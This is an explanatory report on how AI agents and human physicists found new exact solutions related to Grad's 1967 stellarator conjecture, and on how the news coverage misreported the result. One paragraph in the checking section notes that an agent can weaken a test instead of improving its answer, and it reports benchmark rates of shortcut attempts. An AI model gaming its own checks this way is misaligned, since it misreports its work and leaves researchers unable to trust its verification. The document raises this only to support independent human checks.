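They ran it in Google Antigravity, which Google DeepMind describes as an "agent-first development platform". An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer, such as writing a program, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. Several agents can work on the same problem, each with its own job. In one of Rao's robot demonstrations, the user tells Argon to have two more agents check a step before the robot takes it, one watching the foot and the other the hand.

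Antigravity also has Teamwork, a framework for larger projects. Google (2026) wrote in August that Teamwork lets teams of agents "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days". Issan and colleagues mention only "a small team of agents" and don't say how many agents there were, what each one did, or whether they used Teamwork.

### From Landreman's paper to a proposal

The agents started with Landreman's paper and a list of the open questions it raised. The paper contains both of his constructions in full, so the agents didn't have to discover that a stretched Solov'ev plasma can stay in balance, or that a field turning steadily with height leads to a solvable equation. They proposed the solutions without stellarator symmetry from this material.

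Issan and colleagues write that they chose the problem. They may have picked the symmetry question from the list, or they may have chosen only Landreman's paper and let the agents find a question they could answer. In the second case the agents did more of the research, because choosing a question that is both open and within reach is a large part of a scientist's skill.

The authors also "steered the agents", which could mean anything from telling them to continue to suggesting which constant to change. Landreman, one of the authors, knew the two constructions better than anyone. The disclosure shows that the agents proposed the new solutions, but not whether the authors gave them hints.

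It calls the agents' model just "Gemini 4" and mentions Argon by name only for drafting and for writing code. The two are probably the same, since Argon was the only Gemini 4 model Google had announced by then.

### What happened within hours

The claim about speed comes from a single sentence: "Promising candidates appeared within hours." A candidate here is a proposed formula that might turn out to be wrong, or to be a known solution written in a different form. The hours run from the start of the agents' work to the first formulas worth pursuing, and don't include the checks, the derivations or the writing. The sentence doesn't specify how many hours passed, or whether candidates for both families appeared in that time.

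Landreman submitted his paper on 22 September, and the paper with Gemini is dated 15 days later. If the Google team began when Landreman's paper became public, the whole project took about two weeks. They could have started earlier, because Landreman may have shared a draft with his future co-authors. Two weeks would be very fast for a paper with two new families of exact solutions, but much longer than a few hours.

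### Checking a candidate

Gemini also wrote symbolic and numerical programs to test the formulas. A symbolic program manipulates the formulas themselves, as a person would on paper, and has to reduce the difference between (∇×B)×B and ∇p to exactly zero. A numerical program calculates both expressions at many points and compares them. It catches most mistakes quickly, but agreement at those points doesn't prove that the forces balance everywhere.

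Such tests can separate good candidates from bad ones. For example, to break the symmetry of the ι = 2 family, one can look for a term that changes sign with the height Z and adds nothing to the left side of the Grad–Shafranov equation. Three such terms are Z, R²Z and R⁴Z − (4/3)R²Z³. Landreman's stretch then works only if the vertical tension at a given height is the same at every distance R from the vertical axis. The table gives this tension at height zero for each term, after multiplying the term by 0.1 and adding it to Landreman's starting plasma.

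| Added term | Vertical tension at R = 1 | Vertical tension at R = 1.2 | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Z | −0.200 | −0.200 | Forces can balance, but the plasma is not new |
| 0.1 R²Z | −0.200 | −0.200 | Forces balance, and the plasma is new |
| 0.1 (R⁴Z − (4/3)R²Z³) | −0.200 | −0.161 | No pressure can balance the force |

The third candidate fails after a few lines of arithmetic, and an agent could discard it without asking anyone. The second is the term that Issan and colleagues published.

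The first is more misleading. Z² + 0.1Z equals (Z + 0.05)² minus a small constant, so after a matching adjustment to the long-way field, the new term only moves Landreman's plasma down by 0.05. A program that tests the half-turn about a line at height zero would find the symmetry broken, although the plasma is symmetric about a line 0.05 lower. Substituting the formula into the equations can't reveal this mistake, because the forces do balance.

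Someone therefore has to check whether a correct formula also means what it appears to mean. Issan and colleagues ran "several rounds of adversarial review", in which the reviewer looks for faults in the result. They don't list the objections or say whether the reviewers were people, other agents or both.

Another reason for people to check the work themselves is that the same model proposed the formulas and wrote the tests. An agent that has to pass a test can weaken the test instead of improving its answer. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of the launch post, Google reported that attempts at shortcuts had dropped to 2 per cent on coding benchmarks. That rate is low, but still too high for scientists to trust a proof only because the model's own program accepts it.

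Issan and colleagues added their own checks to Gemini's tests. They write that they repeated every derivation independently and checked it symbolically. They also refined the interpretation, rewrote the manuscript that Gemini had partly drafted, and accepted full responsibility for the content. Readers can test the published formulas themselves, as they can Landreman's.

### Why the task suited a model

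Issan and colleagues don't discuss why the agents succeeded. One plausible explanation is that the task suited current models unusually well, partly because the new formulas differ so little from the old ones. That similarity is easier to see in hindsight. Landreman had worked through both constructions and still listed the question as open. But a model that can try many small changes to a known formula has a good chance of finding a similar one that works, if one exists.

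Landreman had also stated precisely what was missing, an exact equilibrium with nested surfaces but without stellarator symmetry, so the agents knew what would count as success. But a precise question isn't enough by itself. Exact quasisymmetry was on the same list and is just as well defined, but it may have no solutions except axisymmetric ones, so agents could search for others indefinitely without learning whether to stop.

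The third advantage is that candidates are quick to test. Agents can propose a formula, substitute it, find where it fails and try again many times before a person has to look at anything. Agents would have to wait for people at every step in a field where each test needs an experiment, or where experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

Google's earlier successes with Teamwork fit this explanation. In August it reported that agents running on an older model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, where the proofs ran to more than 40 pages and were verified in Lean. The agents also wrote a simulator of a computer processor, whose timing was within 0.71 per cent of real hardware, and made widely used software libraries faster. Lean can check a proof and a clock can time a program, so the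 agents could learn from their failures without waiting for a person to judge their work. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google chose what to include and did not say how many problems its agents had failed to solve.

It also seems unlikely that the result depended on an ability unique to Argon. Landreman had used GPT-6 Astra Pro, a model from a different company. In Google DeepMind's own comparison with the standard version, GPT-6 Astra, Argon scored higher on RiemannBench (76 per cent against 72) but lower on Terminal-Bench-Science (52.9 per cent against 63.3). Two models of roughly similar strength produced exact solutions of the same equations within weeks of each other. But Landreman was involved in both projects, so they don't show how much was due to the models and how much to having a stellarator expert use them.

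### Three ways to divide the work

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues planned their proof themselves and left the details to AI models. Issan and colleagues instead had AI agents propose the solutions, and concentrated on testing and explaining them. Landreman's disclosure is too short for such a close comparison.

### Google's account and the missing details

Google presented the result modestly. The summary of the launch post mentions it in one sentence, among several scientific uses of Argon that include designing new enzymes and discovering a chromosomal rearrangement that routine software had missed for years. The sentence credits a team at Google and Landreman with discovering "a broader class of counterexamples to Grad's conjecture", which could serve as benchmarks for stellarator codes. This agrees with the paper. "Broader" implies that a narrower class was already known, and Google does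 not claim there that Argon settled the conjecture or worked alone.

Google was using the result to promote a product six days after the date on the paper, and most of the authors are Google employees. This doesn't affect the mathematics, which anyone can check, but it matters more for the description of how the agents worked, because outsiders have to rely on the authors' account.

Issan and colleagues include neither the prompts nor the logs of what the agents tried, so readers can't examine that work from the paper. Either would help to show how strongly the agents were steered. If a prompt had mentioned the integration constant in Landreman's second family, for example, the agents would have had much less left to discover than if it had only asked them to remove the symmetry. Google does publish such material in other cases, such as Rao's post on robotics, which includes sample prompts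 beside the demonstrations.

They also don't report the number of runs or the failed attempts. A method that finds a new family of solutions in one run out of two is far more useful to a physicist than one that needs two hundred. The failures would be especially informative because the paper answers one of the six questions on Landreman's list. The agents may have tried the other five and found nothing, or the authors may have told them to work only on stellarator symmetry. Without that information, the result is good evidence that such agents can solve a problem of this kind, but weak evidence about how often they do.

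The paper also doesn't give the computing cost or the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the agents used. At launch, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Argon, so 50 million output tokens would have cost $500. Without the token count, readers can't tell whether the search would have cost an outside laboratory a few dollars or many thousands.

Someone could find out some of this by repeating the attempt. Landreman's paper is public, and Google is offering 10,000 scientists six months of free use of Antigravity at the highest level. A fair repetition would have to keep the agents off the internet, where they could now look up the answer, and use a model whose training data did not include it.

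## Were the headlines right?

The headlines were right that Gemini had helped find new counterexamples to a 1967 conjecture, but wrong that it had overturned the conjecture, because Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had already done that in September. Some reports were much more accurate than others, and one outlet gave the same article both a fair headline and a badly misleading one.

### Six reports in four weeks

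News coverage mentioned the conjecture's age before Gemini was involved. On 30 September, Darth Sahara (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Pro помогла опровергнуть 59-летнюю гипотезу о невозможности сложных стеллараторов*, wrote on the Russian technology site iXBT that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had helped to refute a 59-year-old hypothesis that complex stellarators are impossible. Most of the article follows Landreman's paper closely. Darth Sahara explains that Landreman used the model to search for the solutions and then checked the equations by hand. The article ends with open questions, including whether similar solutions exist without stellarator symmetry.

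The main fault of Darth Sahara's article is that it credits Landreman with the refutation. Landreman names Gómez-Serrano and colleagues in the first paragraph of his paper as the people who falsified the conjecture, but the article leaves them out. The headline is also too strong. Grad doubted that perfectly smooth equilibria could exist without a symmetry, and engineers went on building complicated stellarators anyway. The article calls Landreman a physicist at Type One Energy, but he works at the University of Maryland and consults for the company.

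The first reports about Gemini's part came out after Google released Argon to the public on 13 October. Two days later, InternetUA's *Від квантових алгоритмів до термоядерного синтезу* (2026) gave the fusion result two sentences in a list of things the model could do. It said Argon had "helped find new solutions" with scientists from the University of Maryland, and that researchers would use the solutions to test stellarator simulations. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, took this from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from the website Interesting Engineering.

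This third-hand report is the closest of the six to the paper, although it has two small errors. It calls the formulas solutions of Grad's hypothesis, but they solve the equilibrium equations and contradict the hypothesis. Also, only one of the four authors, Landreman, is from Maryland.

The Hungarian news site Index covered the result even more briefly. In one passage of *Dübörög az AI-verseny, elképesztő, mire képes ez az új modell*, Gábor (2026) wrote on 18 October that Argon solves the mathematical mysteries of fusion reactors, reorganises programs of forty million lines and tells fortunes from cards.

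The result got its own news story on 20 October, when the technology site TechRadar published an article by Efosa Udinmwen. The article had several headlines, because news sites often write separate ones for search engines, social media and news apps. The social media version was *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026). In the page's own title, Argon "helps shatter" a long-standing theory. For Apple News, TechRadar began with "It's over, AI won" and wrote that Argon "shatters" the conjecture "in just a few hours". Readers could get quite different ideas of the article depending on which headline they saw.

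The page's web address also contains the "shatters" wording. Sites usually form the address from the first headline and keep it when editors change the headline, so TechRadar may have toned its headline down later.

On the same day, Techgear reported that Argon had solved the problem within hours. The last of the six reports, Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear* (2026), came out in Spain on 28 October. Its full headline says that Argon toppled a conjecture "intact since 1967" in hours. The summary underneath says, more carefully, that Argon took hours to find candidates that generalise existing solutions, and that people verified every step.

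The table lists the reports and papers in chronological order. Papers are dated by their submission to the preprint server arXiv. Landreman cites the refutation by Gómez-Serrano and colleagues as very recent, so theirs came first.

| Date in 2026 | Event | AI models credited |
|---|---|---|
| September | Gómez-Serrano and colleagues submit their refutation | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 |
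| 22 September | Landreman submits two families of explicit solutions | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon | |
| 30 September | Darth Sahara reports on Landreman's paper in iXBT | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| 5 October | Issan and colleagues submit solutions without stellarator symmetry | Gemini 4 |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon to the public | |
| 15 October | InternetUA reports "new solutions" | Gemini 4 Argon |
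| 18 October | Gábor mentions fusion in Index | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 20 October | TechRadar and Techgear report a breakthrough within hours | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 October | Qué! reports that the conjecture has fallen | Gemini 4 Argon |

Issan and colleagues submitted their paper on 5 October, 13 days after Landreman's submission. The date printed on their paper is 7 October.

### Techgear's claims and the paper it cites

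Techgear cites the paper by Issan and colleagues as its source, so readers can compare its claims with the original.

The most important claim, that Argon solved the problem, conflicts with the paper's own abstract. Its second sentence describes Landreman's two families as "recently discovered" counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, and Issan and colleagues present their own formulas as a generalisation of his. A single valid counterexample refutes a conjecture, so Landreman had already refuted this one. The agents did answer a narrower open question, whether explicit solutions can exist without stellarator symmetry.

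The figure of 59 years is correct for the conjecture, which Grad published in 1967, but not for the question about stellarator symmetry, which Landreman posed on 22 September. That question hardly arose in this form before then, because nobody had an exact formula for an asymmetric ring of this kind from which to remove stellarator symmetry.

The claim of "a few hours" is accurate for the first promising formulas but not for the finished result. InternetUA reports that on a different task, Argon spent 11 hours studying a large open-source program and proposed six improvements, two of which passed human checks. Comparable figures are missing for the fusion work.

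Techgear's claim of a complete proof is partly right. The paper contains a full derivation that the new fields satisfy the equilibrium equations. These solutions are exact and smooth and have none of the symmetries that Grad allowed as exceptions, so they would have been enough to disprove the conjecture if nobody had published anything in September. But the agents proposed formulas, and the authors independently rederived every result, so the agents did not deliver this derivation as a finished proof within hours.

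The word "proof" may also remind readers of the computer-checked proofs that AI models have recently helped write. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues have such a proof of their refutation, written in Lean. InternetUA also mentions a Lean check, but for another of Argon's results, a component of a quantum algorithm that reduced the resources needed for the computation more than a hundredfold. Issan and colleagues checked their formulas with symbolic algebra instead.

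Techgear also wrongly described Argon as a specialised mathematical model. Google built it for general use, companies use it to write software, and the tasks in Gábor's list have little in common. The error made the result sound less impressive than it is, because readers might expect a system built only for mathematics to find new solutions to equations.

The remaining claim, that the problem was about stabilising plasma, confuses stability with equilibrium. Grad's conjecture and the paper are only about equilibrium. Issan and colleagues do not predict when fusion reactors will work.

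### A misleading headline made of true statements

TechRadar's strongest headline combines three true claims: the conjecture is 59 years old, the paper contains counterexamples to it, and the first candidates appeared within hours. But a reader who reads them in one sentence will conclude that nobody had refuted the conjecture until Argon did so in an afternoon.

Google's summary had been more precise, referring to a "broader class of counterexamples". TechRadar's headline for Apple News does not indicate that earlier counterexamples existed.

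TechRadar also contrasted "59 years of humans" with "a few hours of AI". The first figure is the age of the conjecture, while the second is the time it took to find the first candidates for a different question, about stellarator symmetry. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues spent roughly two months refuting the conjecture. Work on the symmetry question took at most a few weeks, including those few hours.

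TechRadar was also wrong to say in a summary that people had "stalled for 59 years". Lortz constructed smooth rings without axisymmetry in 1970, Bruno and Laurence found solutions with stepped pressure in 1996, and Drivas and colleagues came close to a counterexample in 2025. One of the two new families starts from a type of plasma that Solov'ev described in 1968.

The papers don't describe a contest that AI won either, because people and AI models worked together on all three. A headline that names only Gemini also leaves out OpenAI's model, which had helped find the solutions that Google's agents generalised.

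Qué! made a similar mistake in its headline. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had refuted the conjecture more than a month before 28 October. The summary partly corrects this by mentioning candidates, a generalisation and human checks, all of which agree with the paper. But it also describes the solutions as "blocked since 1967", although Argon generalised Landreman's solutions, which were five weeks old.

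### What the result deserved

The result was still worth reporting. Landreman had listed the lack of stellarator symmetry as an open problem, and iXBT had repeated it to a general audience five days before Issan and colleagues submitted their answer. AI agents proposed formulas for both of Landreman's families that turned out to be exact.

The solutions can also be used to test programs that compute stellarator equilibria, a practical use that most of the headlines leave out. The new formulas can reveal errors in the part of a program that handles fields without this symmetry, which Landreman's solutions can't do because that part of the calculation is zero for them. InternetUA mentioned such tests in its two sentences but didn't explain the role of the symmetry.

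An accurate headline could have been "Google's AI agents extend recent counterexamples to a 1967 fusion conjecture". TechRadar's social media version, about new solutions for magnetic fields, is fairly close. Its only real fault is the mention of fusion reactors, because the formulas describe idealised plasmas and no reactor has been designed around them. "Helps shatter" is harder to defend, because the new counterexamples weren't needed to refute the conjecture, although they add to the evidence against it.

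News coverage up to early December contains no correction from any of the six outlets and no public comment on the headlines by Landreman, his co-authors or other physicists. However, a short correction or social media post would be easy to miss.

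## Which further solutions were found in the following weeks?

Landreman listed six directions for further work in September, and researchers covered most of them within about nine weeks. Issan and colleagues removed stellarator symmetry in early October. By 25 November, researchers had also found exact solutions for any number of field periods, for vacuum fields, and for force-free fields, in which the current runs only along the field lines. A constant irrational ι is now known to be possible in a plasma with pressure, although nobody has published a formula for one. None of these papers contains an exactly quasisymmetric equilibrium.

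### Any number of field periods

The explicit solutions of September and early October all have two field periods. Most stellarators have at least three, and the Large Helical Device in Japan has ten. *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026), published on 6 November, gives formulas for every whole number N of field periods. Lucas José joined the team from the first Gemini paper for this work. The derivation starts from the field lines instead of the field, by writing down the position of a point that moves along a line with velocity B.

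Seen from above, that position is the sum of three arrows laid end to end, each turning at its own steady rate. The point also rises and falls N times per trip around the ring. The lengths of the arrows and the size of the vertical wave differ between field lines and are initially unknown.

Force balance explains why there are three arrows. The pressure is constant along a field line, so the terms in the equations that oscillate along the line must cancel out. The vertical wave produces terms that oscillate N and 2N times per trip. Two arrows whose rates differ by N turns per trip also produce an oscillation of N per trip, because the angle between them goes through N full turns. Three arrows with rates spaced N apart produce oscillations of N and 2N and nothing faster, so they can cancel the terms from the vertical wave. This reduces the three-dimensional problem to a few simple equations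 for the arrows' lengths.

The magnetic axis of the simplest solution with N = 3 shows the cancellation. The middle arrow has length zero there, and the axis is

x + iy = e^(iζ) − e^(7iζ)/49

z = 2 sin 3ζ / (3√7)

where ζ runs from 0 to 2π. The distance from the vertical axis varies only between 0.98 and 1.02, and the height between −0.25 and 0.25. The square of the horizontal speed is 50/49 − (2/7) cos 6ζ, and the square of the vertical speed is 2/7 + (2/7) cos 6ζ. The cosines cancel in the sum, which is always 64/49, so the field strength is 8/7 everywhere on this wavy axis.

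For the axis to go round the ring once, one of the arrows must make exactly one turn per trip. This can be the arrow with the lowest, middle or highest rate, and each choice gives a family of solutions. A minus sign in the table means the arrow turns the opposite way.

| Turns per trip of the three arrows | For N = 5 | ι | Possible N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 + N, 1 + 2N | 1, 6, 11 | 0 | 1 or more |
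| 1 − N, 1, 1 + N | −4, 1, 6 | 0 or ±N | 2 or more for ι = 0, 3 or more for ι = ±N |
| 1 − 2N, 1 − N, 1 | −9, −4, 1 | ±N | 3 or more |

Two of the families contain solutions with ι = 5 and five field periods, but they differ in thickness. The flux surfaces stay nested up to about ψ = 0.006 when the arrows turn −4, 1 and 6 times, and up to about ψ = 0.05 when they turn −9, −4 and 1 times. The higher limit allows a much larger plasma and a higher beta.

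Every field line in all three families closes after one trip, and every trip takes time 2π, so the Hamada condition holds. However, ι must be zero or equal to the number of field periods, and it cannot vary from surface to surface. An explicit plasma with both pressure and shear still requires the formulas with two periods.

The simplest solutions, with ι = 0 and no middle arrow, have vertical mirror planes. They are the first explicit examples of the kind of ring that Lortz proved to exist in 1970. Unlike his proof, the new formulas guarantee nested surfaces and don't require low pressure. These rings are consistent with Grad's conjecture as mathematicians worded it in 2020, because that wording exempts plasmas with a mirror plane. Moving the magnetic axis outwards adds the middle arrow and removes the mirror planes while ι stays zero, and the conjecture doesn't exempt the resulting rings.

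### Outside the plasma, and stability

For the mirror-symmetric rings, Issan and colleagues also worked out a magnetic field in a thin shell outside the plasma. No current flows in the shell, and the field there joins the plasma's field at the boundary without a jump. Some equilibrium codes need such a field because they calculate the position of the plasma's surface instead of taking it as given.

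The outer field is a power series in ψ − δ, where δ is the value of ψ at the boundary. Each coefficient follows from earlier ones by differentiation. A truncated series still gives a field that has no curl and matches the plasma exactly, but its divergence is not quite zero. Keeping more terms reduces this error. In the example with N = 3, the series includes powers up to the tenth and the shell extends to ψ = 1.2δ. The other rings carry a net current the long way round, so their outer field would need an extra part that generally has to be calculated numerically.

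The paper also contains a proof that all three families are unstable. The instability is an interchange, in which neighbouring bundles of field lines swap places and take their plasma with them. In these rings the volume inside a surface is proportional to the magnetic flux inside it, so a pure swap costs no energy and releases none. Adding a small movement along the flux surfaces, of relative size ε, changes the energy at each point in proportion to

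−2ε + ε²(|B|² + γp)

where γ is a positive constant that describes how the gas responds to compression. For small ε the negative term is larger, so the total energy falls and the disturbance can grow. The equilibria remain exact solutions and valid tests for codes, but a plasma described by these equations would not stay in them.

### Fields made by coils alone

Landreman had also asked about vacuum fields. Any set of coils makes a vacuum field, but it is hard to find one without axisymmetry whose field lines lie on nested tori throughout a ring. Researchers at Oak Ridge and Princeton each found exact examples in October.

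López (2026), in *Exact nonsymmetric vacuum magnetic field with nested toroidal flux surfaces*, assigns a complex number c to every point of the ring by solving a cubic equation:

2ic³ + (x − iy + 2)c² − 2zc − (x + iy) = 0

The magnetic field is the gradient of the angle of c. That angle satisfies Laplace's equation, so the field has neither curl nor divergence. Along a field line, the magnitude of c stays constant while its angle makes one full turn, which brings the line back to its starting point. On each trip, every line off the axis winds once round the short way, in the negative direction, so ι = −1.

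A cubic equation has three solutions, and the construction works only if the same one can be picked all the way round the ring. López used a computer to prove that this is possible, because the other two solutions always stay clearly distinguishable from the right one. The program divided the region into small boxes and calculated guaranteed upper and lower bounds in each.

López called it an open question whether such a vacuum field could have shear. Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Nonsymmetric Vacuum Magnetic Fields with Nested Toroidal Surfaces*, found fields with shear. Their coordinates are made of curved surfaces that share foci, such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids. In a plane, every solution of Laplace's equation is locally the real part of a function of one complex variable. In these coordinates, a sum of two such functions gives a solution in three dimensions.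 They choose Jacobi elliptic functions, which repeat in two directions of the complex plane. One period fits the trip round the ring, so the field closes on itself.

Their parameters control both ι and the shear. One field has ι = 1/√5, or about 0.447, on every surface. Two others have ι = √2/7, about 0.202, on the axis. In one, ι falls by 27 per cent towards the edge, and in the other it rises by 2 per cent. The surfaces are nested even where ι is rational and the field lines close.

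The comparison table that Issan and colleagues published in November lists two field periods for the Princeton fields and one for López's field. Some of the Princeton fields have stellarator symmetry, but López's does not. The Princeton group left for later work which external currents would produce one of its fields.

### A current that exerts no force

On 25 November the same group answered the question about force-free fields, which obey ∇×B = λB. *Exact force-free three-dimensional toroidal equilibria and the sawtooth q(0) problem* (Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for fields with a constant λ and nested tori, again using surfaces with common foci. When λ is constant the equation is linear, as it is for a vacuum field, so adding two solutions gives a third. Solutions for a plasma with pressure cannot generally be added in this way.

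In the main example, ι falls from just over 1.004 on the axis to about 0.99 at the outer wall, so it passes through 1. At that value, every field line closes after going once around the long way and once around the short way. This field has a smooth torus there, whereas an irregular field would tend to form an island.

The example also has the least magnetic energy of all fields with the same wall, magnetic flux and helicity (a measure of how much the field lines twist and link). No movement of the plasma inside that fixed wall can lower the energy, so, unlike in the rings with N field periods, the ideal equations allow no instability unless the wall moves. The fields have no pressure gradient, though, and pressure drives many of the instabilities that trouble fusion devices.

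Sengupta and colleagues apply the fields to tokamaks, where the core repeatedly heats up and then cools suddenly in a "sawtooth" crash. An older model by Kadomtsev predicts that ι on the axis is at most 1 after a crash; some measurements support this and others contradict it. The new fields show that a relaxed core can have ι above 1 on the axis, but not how a plasma would reach that state.

### A plasma with no symmetry at all

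The solutions in the first Gemini paper look the same after a half-turn about the vertical axis, and the rings of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues look the same after each of N rotations. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, published by Kooper de Lacy and Naoki Sato on 13 November, shows that a smooth plasma needs no symmetry at all. Their ring has pressure, nested surfaces and ι = 2, and no rotation or reflection maps it onto itself, even if the field is allowed to reverse.

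They build it outwards from a circular magnetic axis, as Mercier did in the 1960s, by writing the position of each field line and the pressure as power series in the distance from the axis. At each order some freedom remains. They use it once, to give the cross-sections a slightly triangular shape whose strength varies round the ring as

g(θ) = cos 3θ + sin 5θ

The cosine repeats after a third of a turn and the sine after a fifth, so their sum repeats only after a full turn. Reversing the direction of θ leaves the cosine unchanged but changes the sign of the sine. These two facts exclude every symmetry that moves the axis, and a separate calculation of the pressure excludes reflection in the plane of the axis.

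Physicists usually keep only the first few terms of such a series and do not know whether the full series converges. De Lacy and Sato proved that theirs converges close to the axis. It helps that every line is closed, because the corrections then involve no division by numbers close to zero. But the proof doesn't establish a useful thickness for the ring. With terms up to the eighteenth degree, the largest force imbalance they measured was about a hundred-millionth of the pressure force at a distance of roughly 0.07 from the axis, and 3.6 per cent at 0.17.

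### Knotted rings and irrational twist

Landreman had also suggested looking for plasmas with a constant irrational ι, which would contain no rational surfaces. The first examples were axisymmetric. In *Seifert type magnetohydrostatic equilibria in rotationally symmetric toroidal domains*, Peralta-Salas and Slobodeanu (2026) proved that thin axisymmetric rings can have any nonzero constant ι, rational or irrational. With ι = 3/2, for example, each field line off the axis forms a trefoil, the simplest knot. These rings do not contradict Grad, who exempted axisymmetric plasmas, but a stronger result in November built on them.

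Alberto Enciso, Javier Peñafiel-Tomás and Daniel Peralta-Salas obtained that result in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type*. They take one of these rings and imagine a longer tube that runs round it several times, with all its turns occupying the same space. They then shift the turns apart, weaving them round one another like the strands of a braid. Every knot can be drawn as a closed braid, so the tube can form any knot, including the unknotted ring. Two turns are enough for a trefoil.

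The magnetic field moves with the tube, and the hard part is keeping the forces balanced as the tube deforms. An irrational ι prevents division by zero, but not by very small numbers. With ι = √2, the expression mι − n from Grad's argument is 0.071 for m = 5 and n = 7, 0.012 for m = 29 and n = 41, and 0.002 for m = 169 and n = 239.

The three mathematicians avoid these divisions by following the electric current instead of the magnetic field. In the starting ring, the current runs the long way round, and the troublesome patterns vary along it at a rate that never drops below a fixed minimum. They can therefore solve for those patterns even when ι is extremely close to infinitely many fractions. They then use a Nash–Moser argument, as Gómez-Serrano and colleagues did, to obtain an exact solution.

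The resulting plasmas are smooth, can have any constant nonzero ι, and need not have any symmetry. This shows that an irrational ι is compatible with pressure and asymmetry, but the proof gives no formula of the kind Landreman had suggested looking for. Among these results, only the Princeton group's vacuum fields are explicit and asymmetric with a constant irrational ι.

The method gives a weaker result for plasmas with shear. The fields it produces can have any finite number of derivatives, but not infinitely many, because the permitted shear shrinks as the required number of derivatives grows.

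These results also matter for the narrower conjecture that Drivas and colleagues suggested in 2025, about fields whose lines cover almost every surface densely. Landreman does not mention it, and none of the later papers claims that his solutions with shear refute it. The theorem about knots is more directly relevant, because if ι is irrational, every line off the axis covers its surface densely. An unknotted ring of this kind with no symmetry therefore appears to contradict the narrower conjecture too, though Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas don't draw that conclusion.

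### AI in the later papers

At least six of the papers from October and November disclose the use of AI, in addition to the first Gemini paper.

| Paper | AI tools | Use the authors describe |
|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues, vacuum fields | OpenAI Codex, Claude Code | Derivations, calculations, tests of codes, literature searches, drafting |
| López | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | A team of agents discovered the solutions under López's direction |
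| Issan and colleagues, field periods | Gemini 4 in Antigravity | Agents worked on a problem the authors chose, with their guidance |
| De Lacy and Sato | GPT-6 Astra Ultra | Assistance in discovering the solution, and editing |
| Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas | ChatGPT | Mathematical exploration, calculations, literature searches, drafting |
| Sengupta and colleagues, force-free fields | OpenAI Codex, Claude Code | Calculations, literature searches, drafting |

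López gives the most specific credit, saying that GPT-6 Astra proposed the connection to a 1997 paper by the mathematicians Baird and Wood, which contains the representation behind the cubic equation. Finding a forgotten tool in another field differs from varying a formula that a physicist has just published.

The second Gemini paper is clearer than the first about who chose the question, because the authors state that they posed the problem of finding equilibria with three or more field periods. They don't say who thought of the three arrows, and they make no claim about hours.

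Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear in the table, so progress on these equations did not depend on one company's system. The disclosures are too short to show how far each group would have got without AI. The speed of the results suggests that AI helped, but Landreman's list and the first formulas would have attracted people to the subject anyway.

### Exact quasisymmetry

The last item on Landreman's list was exact quasisymmetry, the symmetry in field strength that keeps even trapped particles close to their flux surfaces. None of the new papers contains a non-axisymmetric equilibrium that is exactly quasisymmetric.

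As a partial result, Sengupta, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Vacuum magnetic fields with exact quasisymmetry near a flux surface. Part 1*, found vacuum fields that are quasisymmetric near a single flux surface. A whole plasma would need quasisymmetry on every surface from the axis to the edge.

A later approach uses the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, to look for quasisymmetric fields. It assumes that the solutions have a mathematical regularity called the Painlevé property. The Princeton group's October paper uses closely related wave equations for its vacuum fields, and in that case the property follows from the existence of nested surfaces. According to Sengupta and colleagues, it is still an open question whether the property also follows from quasisymmetry.

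They also followed one trapped particle for three circuits of its drift in a vacuum field with ι = √2/7 on the axis. It drifted across the magnetic surfaces, but along a closed path, so it kept coming back. Particles can therefore stay confined without quasisymmetry, at least in some cases. This one orbit does not establish that other trapped particles in the same field would also return.

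## What does the result change for fusion research?

The solutions that Issan and colleagues published in October are mainly useful for testing equilibrium codes, the programs physicists use to design and operate stellarators. Issan and colleagues name this use in the first sentence of their abstract. The solutions also extend the September finding that a plasma far from axisymmetry can have perfect flux surfaces. But they don't help solve most of the hard problems of a fusion power plant.

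### What the codes compute

Designers want to choose the shape and pressure of a plasma, so they use a code instead of formulas like these. They specify the shape of the outermost flux surface, the total magnetic flux running the long way round, the pressure on each surface, and either the current or ι on each surface. The code then calculates the surfaces and the field inside.

The most widely used code is VMEC. Panici, Conlin and colleagues compared it with a newer code, DESC, in *The DESC stellarator code suite* (2023). Both codes assume that nested flux surfaces fill the whole plasma. They describe the surfaces as sums of waves and search for the right size, or coefficient, of each wave. VMEC looks for the combination of coefficients with the least energy, because the forces balance there, as they do for a ball at the bottom of a bowl. DESC calculates the unbalanced force, (∇×B)×B − ∇p,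 throughout the plasma and adjusts the coefficients to make that force as small as possible.

Assuming nested surfaces makes the calculation fast, but the assumption may be false. *Applications of Poincaré Boundary Condition for 3D Ideal MHD Equilibrium and Optimization* (Elmacioglu, Panici and colleagues, 2026) points out that islands and chaotic regions are normal in three-dimensional fields. If the true field has islands, VMEC and DESC still produce nested surfaces and leave some of the force unbalanced. Physicists usually accept a result when the average imbalance is about 1 per cent or less, but they have not agreed on a limit. For a plasma like that of Wendelstein 7-X, Elmacioglu and colleagues cut the imbalance from 0.29 to 0.03 per cent by fixing the shape of a single cross-section instead of the whole outer surface.

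SPEC instead divides the plasma into layers of constant pressure, so the pressure falls in steps, as in the solutions that Bruno and Laurence found in 1996. Flux surfaces have to exist only at the boundaries between layers, so islands or chaos can form inside a layer. SPEC needs much more computing time, which limits its use in searches through many designs.

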